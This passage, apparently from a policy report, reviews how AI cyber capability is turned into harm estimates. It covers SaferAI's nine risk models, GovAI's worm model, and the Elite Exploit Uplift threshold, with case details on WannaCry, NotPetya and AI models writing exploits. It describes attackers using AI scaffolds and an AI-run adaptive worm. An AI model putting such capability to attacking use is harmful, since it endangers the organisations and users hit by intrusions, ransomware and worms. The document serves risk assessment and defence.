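Attackers' skill didn't predict how many targets they reached. The least skilled attacker reached the most systems, although those systems were also the easiest targets. The attackers who reached many victims all had software that passed work to a model and used the results to choose the next step. Classifying attackers by skill would put the FortiGate attacker near the participants in RAND's trial, who worked through a chatbot and mostly got stuck, so it would have poorly predicted a campaign in 55 countries.

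Skill matters more for how difficult a target an attacker can break into. The FortiGate attacker gave up where a professional might have found another way in, and nothing in the campaign suggests that better software alone would have got that person into a well-run bank. Skill and software are also hard to separate, since building GTG-1002's scaffold took skilled people. Four cases that investigators found notable can't show how much each contributes.

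A developer could give novices and professionals the same model in three forms: a chatbot, a free agent scaffold, and a custom system that works on many targets at once. I think the cases support recording both how many targets each person broke into and how hard those targets were. The most urgent combination to test is a person of limited skill using free software against many organisations, which neither RAND nor AISI has tested.

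Such a test would also show whether a lack of skill still limits attackers as it did the FortiGate attacker, who could not adapt when a plan failed in early 2026. The Astra models repaired their own tools in AISI's hardest range, so an attacker using one of them may no longer need to know how to debug an exploit.

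## Nine risk models that turn test scores into expected harm

A developer has to estimate a model's harm before release, but investigators can describe how attackers used it only after the attacks. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine risk models for estimating this harm from test scores, in work led by SaferAI, a French AI safety organisation. Each covers one kind of attack and uses the four-factor formula to estimate its yearly cost with and without AI. The test scores all come from AI working alone, but the estimates cover attackers from amateurs to the most capable states.

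### From a benchmark score to a dollar figure

Murray and colleagues chose the attacks by combining RAND's five levels of attacker with types of target and methods of attack. They kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past and different from each other. They also dropped any attack where they expected AI to make little difference, so the nine scenarios can't show how AI affects cybercrime as a whole.

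They then split each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, which Anthropic also used to classify its banned accounts. MITRE ATT&CK lists 14 "tactics", which are aims such as getting into a network or moving between machines. A risk model includes a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack, so the model multiplies the chances of succeeding at each included tactic.

The next step was a baseline without AI, built from police reports, security companies' surveys and past cases. Much of this data predates attackers' widespread use of AI. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline.

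Murray and colleagues looked at two dozen benchmarks and chose two to represent AI ability. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay researchers to report them, and the risk models use only the tasks where the AI has to find the flaw itself.

Experts then estimated each factor at several levels of AI ability. For instance, they estimated how likely attackers would be to get into the network with an AI that could solve a certain task and every easier one. Each estimate included a best guess and a plausible range.

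A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers. In each run, the computer picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values together. Many thousands of runs produced a range of possible yearly costs. Using one expert per run makes this range wider than mixing experts would, because a pessimist's answers stay together.

Converting a real score into a level on this scale is crude. The best system on BountyBench in 2025 had found five of 47 flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113 and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so Murray and colleagues treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. It had found two of those 14, plus three much harder ones.

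### Nine attackers and their targets

| Scenario | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Small and medium companies, regional banks |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Data-rich organisations such as clinics, law firms and schools |
| Stealing access to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Small and medium companies |
| Flooding services with traffic | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies |
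| Ransomware, small target | OC3 | Companies with 75 to 250 employees |
| Ransomware, large target | OC3 | Companies with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion |
| Sabotage, small target | OC4 | A regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers |
| Sabotage, large target | OC4 | An electricity company with 7 to 9 million customers |
| Espionage | OC5 | A large aerospace and weapons contractor |

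The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs to test whether AI lets the same attacker move up to larger, better-defended victims.

### Ransomware against a small company

Murray and colleagues published one baseline in full, for a gang of about ten people that breaks into small companies through flaws in internet-facing software, steals their data and locks their files. They started from about 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from larger operators. They narrowed these to about 10 by guessing, in turn, how many have around ten members, attack companies of this size, both steal and lock data, and get in through software flaws.

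The finished baseline assumes that each gang makes 200 attempts a year. That number is based on three rough estimates, which were 150 from staff time, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep a gang together. The two higher estimates assumed that 10% of attacks succeed, but the finished baseline puts the chance at 6.4%. At that rate, those two estimates would have been about 550 and 625, so 200 may be too low.

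A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so ransoms add $165,000 per success. The baseline is therefore

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The table compares it with estimates for the best AI of late 2025 and for an AI that solves both benchmarks. The AI figures come from simulated experts. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

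| Factor | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | Both benchmarks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Getting in | 60% (25–90) | 66% (18–93) | 77% (25–92) |
| Running programs | 50% (20–90) | 61% (10–92) | 60% (23–90) |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% (25–90) | 76% (18–95) | 82% (26–95) |
| Moving between machines | 65% (50–80) | 70% (45–86) | 71% (46–89) |
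| Locking the files | 80% (60–90) | 82% (69–93) | 84% (69–95) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $703,000 ($0.3m–$1.8m) | $761,000 ($0.4m–$1.5m) |

In the simulation, the most likely total is $103 million a year with the AI of late 2025 and $196 million with both benchmarks solved. These totals are not directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, which was calculated by multiplying the most likely values together. The same multiplication gives about $258 million and $590 million for the two AI cases, or roughly 2.5 and 5.7 times the baseline.

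The simulated totals peak lower because an attack has many stages, and in most draws at least one stage falls well below its most likely value. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the averages of two simulations.

The uncertainty is far larger than the estimated effect. With the AI of late 2025, the 5th to 95th percentiles run from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range. Part of that uncertainty comes from ransomware itself and also affects the baseline, so the increase may be better known than the total. This supports Murray and colleagues' recommendation to use these risk models for comparisons rather than dollar forecasts.

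### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

The results separate three ways in which AI can help an attacker. Efficacy uplift is an improvement in the chance that an attack succeeds, and volume uplift is an increase in the number of attacks:

efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts without AI)

Multiplying the most likely values for the small-company gang gives an efficacy uplift of about 1.7 and a volume uplift of 1.3 with the AI of late 2025, so efficacy contributes more at first. Once AI solves both benchmarks, both uplifts are about 2.2 and contribute equally.

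Volume uplift was largest for phishing and for data theft with bought passwords. In the data theft scenario, the AI of 2025 increased the number of attacks but not their chance of success. For the large electricity company, the simulated experts estimated that the AI of 2025 could do little to help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve the benchmarks would raise the chance of success.

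Target uplift, the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims, has no formula. Murray and colleagues looked for it by comparing the paired scenarios, but the evidence is weak. As AI improved, more gangs attacked small companies, but hardly any more attacked large ones. More attackers targeted the large electricity company, especially at the highest level of AI ability, but successful attacks on it rose less than those on the small one.

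No single factor drove the results across all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. The AI of 2025 raised expected harm in seven scenarios and lowered it in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers.

Part of that fall comes from the method. Suppose the number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40. Murray and colleagues' formula for the average gives (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to 8 to 12, the average falls to 10, and the risk model has about a quarter fewer gangs even though the expert did not predict any change. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way.

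Across the nine scenarios, AI helped most with the five stages in the ransomware table, but this result also depends partly on a design choice. To save time, Murray and colleagues did not ask for AI estimates where the baseline chance was already 85% or higher, which left only these five stages in the ransomware scenario.

### Human experts and simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only the ransomware scenario for small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. After a first round of estimates, they discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and then gave final estimates.

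For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

For the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the estimates for gangs, attempts and damage are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

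The other eight results are probably too low if the humans were right, but nobody knows whether they were. One human apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, which makes little sense when the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can. They also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but that is weak evidence because one AI model played all five.

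The human experts' disagreements are more useful than their average estimates. When estimating the number of gangs, some argued that the real barrier is being accepted by a ransomware operator, since LockBit, a large operator, had asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others thought newcomers could reuse old ransomware whose code is public. When estimating the number of attempts, some expected AI to automate the slowest technical work, while others doubted gangs would want so much attention. Evidence about real gangs could settle both questions better than another benchmark.

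### What other kinds of test would change

Cybench and BountyBench measure AI working autonomously. The score is the same whether the risk model is about an amateur or a state, so the differences between attackers come entirely from the experts' judgement.

In some places, very little evidence supports that judgement. Phishing had the largest increase with the AI of 2025, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, and the simulated experts relied on what they already knew about AI and email. In the ransomware scenario, the chance that a victim pays depends on the Cybench score because some Cybench tasks involve cryptography. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark is a good guide to negotiation.

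Data from parallel mode would have the clearest effect, because it could replace the estimate of attempts per gang. The staff-time figure of 150 assumes that an average attempt takes about five person-days and that six of the ten members work on attacks. Those six could make six attempts a week, which Murray and colleagues halved to allow for coordination and waiting.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work for GTG-1002. If it did 80% of the work on each ransomware attempt, the same gang could make 1,000 attempts a year instead of 200. That is well above the simulated experts' 95th percentile, even for an AI that solves both benchmarks. With the other factors unchanged, expected harm would be more than four times their most likely estimate for 2025.

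The simulated experts' reasons for their low figure included the greater risk of detection and the need for more servers. A parallel test would show how much those limits matter.

Tests in which experts steer the AI would change a risk model's estimate of how often skilled attackers succeed. In an invented example, professionals get into 60% of suitable networks alone and 75% with AI, while the AI alone gets into 20%. A benchmark of the AI alone would record only the 20%, although the AI makes the professionals' whole attack a quarter more likely to succeed.

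Such tests could also check the prediction that AI slows down the best attackers. The reverse-engineering study gives this prediction some support, because AI sometimes misled the experts, but that study used 2024 models.

### The authors' limits and their defence

Murray and colleagues do not recommend using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that every attacker in a scenario has full access to the AI, so their estimates don't account for safeguards or slow adoption. They also leave out new defences, including those that use AI. Both choices raise the estimates.

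Two other gaps probably lower the estimates. An attack that never happens today has a baseline of zero attackers, and any multiple of zero is still zero. The risk models are therefore least suited to amateurs attempting attacks that were previously far beyond them. The experts also estimated average damage, and people are poor at accounting for rare, enormous losses when they estimate averages. Such losses would matter most for self-spreading programs, which none of the nine scenarios includes.

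Murray and colleagues accept that controlled uplift studies would measure the right thing more directly, but say that such studies are expensive, that nobody could run a realistic one with top state hackers, and that a trial can only test AI that already exists. Their method can produce estimates for abilities that no AI has yet. They also argue that published numbers let critics identify which factor they dispute. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that a numerical prediction can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times more damage and yearly losses hardly change, its makers know to revise it.

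This is a fair defence of building the risk models, but a weaker one of their present numbers, because eight of the nine scenarios depend on an AI's guesses about the effects of AI. Results from the uplift trials could be used in the models without replacing the method, and even one trial with professionals would show whether the experts' guesses were roughly right.

### Using the risk models after the benchmarks saturate

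The abilities that Murray and colleagues called "state of the art" are now out of date. The team based its Cybench level on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the tasks it attempted. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic runs.

GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a working exploit for a hardened browser, could not score higher on Cybench than Opus 4.6. So anyone using the risk models today should start from the "saturated" estimates and treat that level of ability as a minimum. Actual harm could be lower than those estimates, because they are guesses from 2025 and assume that attackers have unrestricted access.

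Replacing the benchmarks helps only for a while. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found no public exploit benchmark hard enough for the model. Two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, soon followed. According to Epoch AI, they showed large differences between models that older tests had not shown. By September, Astra had saturated ExploitBench too. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests designed to stay difficult for years now last only months.

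*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) updated the approach in July. They rejected Cybench as saturated and made The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step company network, their main indicator. They kept BountyBench as a secondary indicator because the best score they list is 5 out of 47. That score is no higher than the 2025 one, so it probably reflects a lack of newer results more than a lack of ability.

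The range is closer to a real attack than a set of puzzles is, but Anterola and colleagues judged it a good match for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. They judged it a partial match for ransomware against large companies and no match for the other seven. It is also an autonomous test, so using it does not improve the evidence on expert-steered or parallel attacks.

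They propose that developers strengthen safeguards once the lower end of a confidence interval for a model's completion rate on the range is above zero. The interval is meant to keep one lucky run from triggering this, but a single success always puts the lower end above zero (at about 0.25% for one success in ten runs). Kimi K3 would meet the condition with its single success.

Anterola and colleagues extend the calculation to how a developer releases a model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. For AI at the level of Mythos Preview, they calculate that keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would mean limiting attackers to about 1.5% of the access they would get from a public release. That implies a public release would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. They describe their inputs as illustrative.

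*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a proposal from January 2026, uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes with a probability attached to each link. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that such a network can include defensive measures among the causes. However, a standard Bayesian network can't represent attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other.

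Jackson and colleagues, who include several of the SaferAI researchers, drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Like Lukošiūtė and Swanda, they think benchmark scores are not enough to estimate risk, and they welcome the move to cyber ranges.

They also warn that new data on attacks without AI, the baseline for measuring uplift, will become scarce as attackers build AI into their ordinary work, often without outsiders noticing. Researchers may then be able to measure uplift only through human uplift trials.

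## One exploit, worldwide damage: a risk model of computer worms

None of the nine risk models covers a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without its author having to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti modelled this case for GovAI, an AI governance research non-profit, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). They looked only at worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many computers, and counted only economic damage.

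According to the risk model, most attackers are held back by lacking one skill, the ability to write a rare kind of exploit called "elite". The model estimates that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write one, the expected damage from a first major worm attack would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra don't include such an exploit, but they do include some of the components of one.

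### WannaCry and NotPetya

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had stolen from the NSA, an American intelligence agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take full control of a machine over the network without a password or any action by its user. About 400 million computers had the flaw before Microsoft released a patch (an update that fixes it) in March 2017, and many users were slow to install it.

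Four weeks after the leak, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours. A security researcher then registered a web address that the worm was trying to contact, which turned out to be a kill switch. The worm didn't encrypt files if the address existed, so registering it prevented most of the further damage. The attackers' accounts received only about $250,000.

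Russian hackers released NotPetya in late June. It entered companies through Ukrainian accounting software, then spread inside their networks using EternalBlue and passwords it collected from infected machines. The passwords let it reach computers that had been patched against EternalBlue. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their data. It spread abroad through foreign companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping company Maersk.

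Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. The NotPetya figure comes mainly from an academic study, which added $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies to an estimated $7.3 billion in losses among their customers. The total may be too high, because competitors probably gained some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred.

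Both worms could have done far more damage. WannaCry's infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours, so ten more hours at that rate would have brought the total to about 78 million computers. If damage had grown in proportion, it would have reached about $670 billion. Halstead and Righetti think that figure is too high because defenders would have disconnected their machines, the worm would have started to run out of new ones, and a company that has already closed loses little more when its remaining computers fail. In scenarios published by the insurer Lloyd's, a worm that encrypts tens of millions of computers costs $85 billion to $193 billion. Security has improved since 2017, so Halstead and Righetti take about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for an attack today.

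### Why the exploit is the bottleneck

An elite exploit has to meet three conditions:

- It needs no action by the victim, such as opening a file or visiting a website.
- It lets the attacker run code on the machine from a distance, with an administrator's privileges or higher.
- It works against software on more than 10 million systems.

A worm that needs people to click on something spreads more slowly, which gives defenders time to warn them. High privileges let a worm destroy backups as well as ordinary files, and they make it easier for the worm to reach other machines on the same network.

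The 2017 leak was close to a natural experiment, because it suddenly gave everyone a few elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti reviewed 17 major worm attacks since 1999. Before 2005, individual hackers launched many of them, some with little more than an email attachment. Better email filters and automatic updates then made this much harder. Only two of the attacks happened after 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, both within three months of the leak.

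Development time and prices also suggest that the exploit is the difficult part of a worm. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year on EternalBlue. Brokers now pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000.

However, the same history shows that attackers needed more than the exploit. Anyone could get EternalBlue for free after the leak, and at least a few amateur hackers presumably wanted to use it, but none released a comparable worm before most people had installed the patch. States launched both attacks, and even North Korea's code was full of errors. Halstead and Righetti accept that if AI helped only with the exploit, the rest of the work could still stop less skilled attackers.

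It is also unclear whether Russia lacked elite exploits of its own. It may have had some and preferred to keep them for spying, since an exploit loses most of its value once defenders discover it. Russia lost nothing by using the leaked ones. Elite exploits were scarce under either explanation, but AI assistance would be decisive for a state only if it couldn't develop them itself.

### A threshold with an attacker, a budget and a result

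Halstead and Righetti define a finding that would signal danger, which they call Elite Exploit Uplift. A study would produce this finding if it showed that access to frontier AI lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, find the necessary flaws and write an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. These hackers are professionals who can manage an operation rated OC2 on RAND's scale but nothing larger.

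The definition specifies who the attacker is, how much time they have and how many of them must succeed. Company thresholds usually leave at least one of these unspecified. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, doesn't specify an attacker or a budget. If a threshold uses a phrase such as "significantly helps", the developer must also decide what result is required.

A trial of this kind would hardly need a comparison group, because respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey thought that almost no hacker at this level could write an elite exploit without better AI, even in a year. If a quarter of the hackers in a trial wrote one in three months, nearly all of that success would be uplift from the AI.

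The trial would still be expensive and dangerous. Twenty hackers working for three months would work about 10,000 hours in total, which would cost about $600,000 at $60 an hour. If five of them succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 49%, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the true success rate was above or below 25%. They would also have five exploits comparable to EternalBlue, which they would have to keep secret until the software makers fixed the flaws.

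The trial could be unnecessary if an autonomous test showed that the model reliably produces an elite exploit with a standard scaffold and an OC2 attacker's budget, because far more than 25% of these hackers could then do the same. RAND's $10,000 budget for OC2 would pay for about 43 attempts of 100 million tokens each, at about $230 per attempt, the rate for the newest model on AISI's Zero Energy range.

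If the model failed on its own, a test with a human partner would be more informative. Modern phones and browsers confine programs to sandboxes, so an elite exploit now often has to combine three or four separate exploits. A model that produces all but one of them would fail alone but save a capable partner most of the work. The partner should be a moderately skilled professional, because a leading researcher might supply an exploit that most OC2 hackers could not.

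Rapid7's work on SharePoint is probably the closest published example of expert steering. Its attack ran code on a server without a login or any action by a user. Halstead and Righetti count a similar SharePoint attack from 2025 as elite. They seem to apply their third condition loosely here. SharePoint probably doesn't run on 10 million servers, yet they exclude a 2001 worm because only a few hundred thousand servers were exposed to it. Rapid7's researchers were well above OC2, so their success doesn't show that the threshold has been met.

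### Who could release a worm, and who would

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025. Only four experts and 13 superforecasters answered the second round, in December and January. The researchers recruited experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Both rounds took place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

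The estimates in the table assume no further improvements in AI. The first two percentage columns show the chance that a typical attacker at each level could do the work within a year. The last shows the chance that at least one attacker at that level would release a data-damaging worm that year if able to. Each cell lists the paper's estimate, then the median expert's, then the median superforecaster's.

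| Attacker | Estimated number | Could write an elite exploit | Could build the rest of the worm | At least one would release it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist (OC1) | About 1 million | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1%, 0%, 1% | 99%, 90%, 99% |
| Individual professional (OC2) | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 8%, 0%, 7% | 85%, 85%, 99% |
| Team of ten (OC3) | 100 to 1,000 | 6%, 1%, 25% | 33%, 5%, 50% | 4%, 60%, 90% |
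| State team of 100 (OC4) | 10 to 50 | 33%, 27%, 70% | 100%, 55%, 95% | 4%, 57%, 18% |
| State team of 1,000 (OC5) | About 5 | 95%, 94%, 95% | 100%, 98%, 99% | 3%, 35%, 5% |

The attackers most likely to want a worm are also the least able to build one, so AI help for individuals could matter a great deal even if the most capable states gained nothing from it.

The risk model multiplies capability by willingness to get the chance, p, of an attack from each level. It then combines the five levels:

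chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

expected damage = chance of at least one attack × damage per attack

With the authors' medians, the chance is about 4% a year, nearly all of it from states. If AI raised the individual professionals' chance of writing the exploit to 25% and changed nothing else, the total would rise only to about 6%, because most of them still couldn't build the rest of the worm. If AI also gave them a 50% chance of building the rest, the total would be about 14%.

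So the risk from these attackers would increase greatly only if AI helped with both parts. Halstead and Righetti think it probably would, since both are programming tasks. That seems right for the models of late 2026, which can build and repair their own attack tools.

The risk model treats everyone at a level as equally capable, which doesn't fit a threshold defined as a share of individuals. Suppose there are 10,000 individual professionals, each with a 0.02% chance of being willing in a given year. The chance that at least one is willing is then about 86%. If 2,500 of them (25%) can make a worm, the chance that at least one of those 2,500 is willing is about 39%. Multiplying 25% by 86% gives only 22%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately.

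### Disagreement about states and gangs

The estimates differ most on whether organised groups would use a worm. The paper's estimate is a 3% chance that the most capable states would be willing to in a given year, while the median expert's estimate was 35%. Since everyone agrees that these states are capable, the experts' figures imply about a 32% chance of an attack from them each year. At that rate, the chance of no such attack in the eight years from 2018 to 2025 would be only about 5%. The paper's lower estimate fits the absence of attacks in those years better, and the experts' median came from only four people.

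States have good reasons not to release worms. A worm is hard to control, and Russia's NotPetya damaged Russian companies too. A state that uses an elite exploit in a worm also loses it for spying. But these reasons are weaker for a state at war, and for North Korea, which has few computers online to protect and needs money.

The gap is even wider for OC3 groups, where the authors estimate 4% and the superforecasters 90%. Criminals usually want to avoid the attention a worm brings. A Ukrainian gang that infected about 10 million computers with the Conficker worm in 2008 never used them for a major attack, because the worm had become too well known. A terrorist group might not mind the attention, although none is known to have launched a major worm.

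These disagreements affect how much risk AI appears to add. If states are already likely to release a worm, the starting risk is high, and new attackers increase it by a smaller proportion.

### How much damage AI would add

In the survey's first round, respondents also estimated the overall risk without dividing it into capability and willingness. The table shows their median answers for 2026.

| | Without better AI | With Elite Exploit Uplift |
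|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Each estimate rises by a factor of three to five. The risk model gives an increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year for the first major attack alone, and its 90% confidence intervals span one to two orders of magnitude. It excludes later attacks because the first could either inspire imitators or lead everyone to improve their security.

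Halstead and Righetti don't believe the respondents' starting figures of $10 billion and $15 billion, because WannaCry and NotPetya together imply an average of only about $1 billion a year since 2009. People can be wrong about the level of a risk and still be roughly right about how much a new ability would multiply it, so the three- to fivefold rise is more credible than the totals. But that estimate is still the opinion of about 20 people who had read a short version of Halstead and Righetti's report.

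### Why a worm needs no parallel operators

The team of ten in the earlier labour calculation could make 20,000 attempts a year with AI. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in seven hours, without anyone supervising each infection. Once someone releases a working worm, the number of victims depends on how many machines have the flaw and how quickly defenders react, and hardly at all on how much labour the attackers have.

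A test in parallel mode would therefore add little to this risk estimate. The average success rate also matters less than it does for ordinary crime. If 1,000 people try to build a worm and 999 fail, the one who succeeds can still cause billions of dollars of damage.

Labour still limits attackers who want to be paid, because a gang can't negotiate with hundreds of thousands of victims at once. Attackers who only want to cause destruction don't need to negotiate. An attacker might also run many agents at once to search for the exploit, but a good autonomous test with a realistic budget is enough to measure that ability.

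### Astra's results against the three conditions

OpenAI had Astra attack a browser and an operating system without ideas from the company's experts. The table compares the results with EternalBlue and with two of Anthropic's findings for Mythos Preview, which Halstead and Righetti examined.

| Exploit | No action by the victim | Remote code with high privileges | Over 10 million systems |
|---|---|---|---|
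| EternalBlue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Astra, browser | No, the browser has to open a file | Remote, but OpenAI doesn't report administrator privileges | Yes |
| Astra, operating system | The attacker must already be on the machine | Full control, but not remote | Probably |
| Mythos Preview, FreeBSD server | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview, Windows | The attacker must already be on the machine | Full control, but not remote | Yes |

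Neither of Astra's exploits would let a worm spread the way WannaCry did. If both worked on the same computer, an attacker could perhaps combine them to take full control remotely, but someone would still have to open the file. Such an attack could still do harm. The ILOVEYOU worm spread through an email attachment that people had to open, and it infected about 50 million computers in 2000, though modern filters would probably stop most of those emails.

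The FreeBSD exploit comes closest, falling short only because relatively few servers run FreeBSD. Halstead and Righetti caution that expert teams with very large computing budgets produced Anthropic's results. That is a fair reason to be careful about applying the results to OC2 hackers, but Anthropic engineers with no security training also got a working remote exploit from the same model overnight.

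OpenAI tested only two targets in depth, so the comparison doesn't rule out that Astra can write an elite exploit. A test for this threshold would start the model outside the target machine, with no user to click on anything, and would count only full control as success. Irregular's phone challenge that begins with an incoming text message is much like this.

Astra's success on Zero Energy is relevant to a different part of the problem, which is moving through a company's network. NotPetya did much of its damage this way, using stolen passwords. But the range doesn't test whether a program can do this on thousands of networks at once.

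### Worms that adapt

A worm could also combine many weaker exploits, or change its methods as it spreads. Halstead and Righetti left such worms out but acknowledge that they might become possible before AI can write elite exploits. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has since demonstrated a worm controlled by AI agents. Scientific American reported that it ran only in an isolated virtual environment, but unlike earlier worms, it doesn't depend on a single weakness.

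For a worm like this, being able to attack many different systems matters more than having one excellent exploit, so cyber ranges would be better evidence than browser tests. The worm would also need a model to make its decisions. A provider could cut off a worm that relied on a commercial service, and a worm that ran an open-weight model on its victims' machines would need victims with enough computing power. These requirements may slow the worm down, but a developer that tests only for elite exploits could miss the danger.

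### Patches, safeguards and dates

The same AI can help defenders find and fix flaws first. The risk model's estimate of added damage leaves this out, so the estimate is probably too high over the long run. Software companies can check a new product before release, and Halstead and Righetti expect the benefits to appear after about 6 to 12 months, as new versions replace old ones.

The first weeks after a patch's release are more dangerous. AI can speed up the writing of both exploits and patches, but people still have to install the patches. Halstead and Righetti guess that it takes two weeks to three months for 90% of users of common software to do so. Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In one test they describe, Mythos Preview produced demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.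 WannaCry arrived two months after Microsoft's patch. Attackers with such a model could strike sooner, when far more computers are unpatched.

The survey's default scenario was a model with no safeguards that anyone could download. Respondents also considered two alternatives. In the first, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. In the second, large software companies and vetted security researchers get unrestricted access for four months before the public can download the model. The median respondent in each group thought either alternative would reduce the risk, but individual answers varied widely.

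Respondents expected refusals to work mainly against hobbyists and individual professionals. This helps considerably with worms, because those are the people most willing to release one. Respondents worried most that a more capable group might steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell the exploits to everyone else. Many also doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders.

OpenAI combined the two approaches when it released Astra, with safeguards for the public and fuller access for vetted defenders. But open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by only about four to seven months, so defenders may get little more time than in the survey's second alternative.

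In 2025, the median expert expected AI to reach Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the report's summary. A later chapter puts each date a year later. At the time, models could find flaws but were poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox flaws, and Mythos Preview later produced 181 on the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative and can't rule out that an unrestricted model at the level of Mythos Preview would already meet the threshold. If the open-weight models that the NCSC expects in 2027 meet it, the survey's default scenario will arrive two to four years earlier than the respondents predicted.
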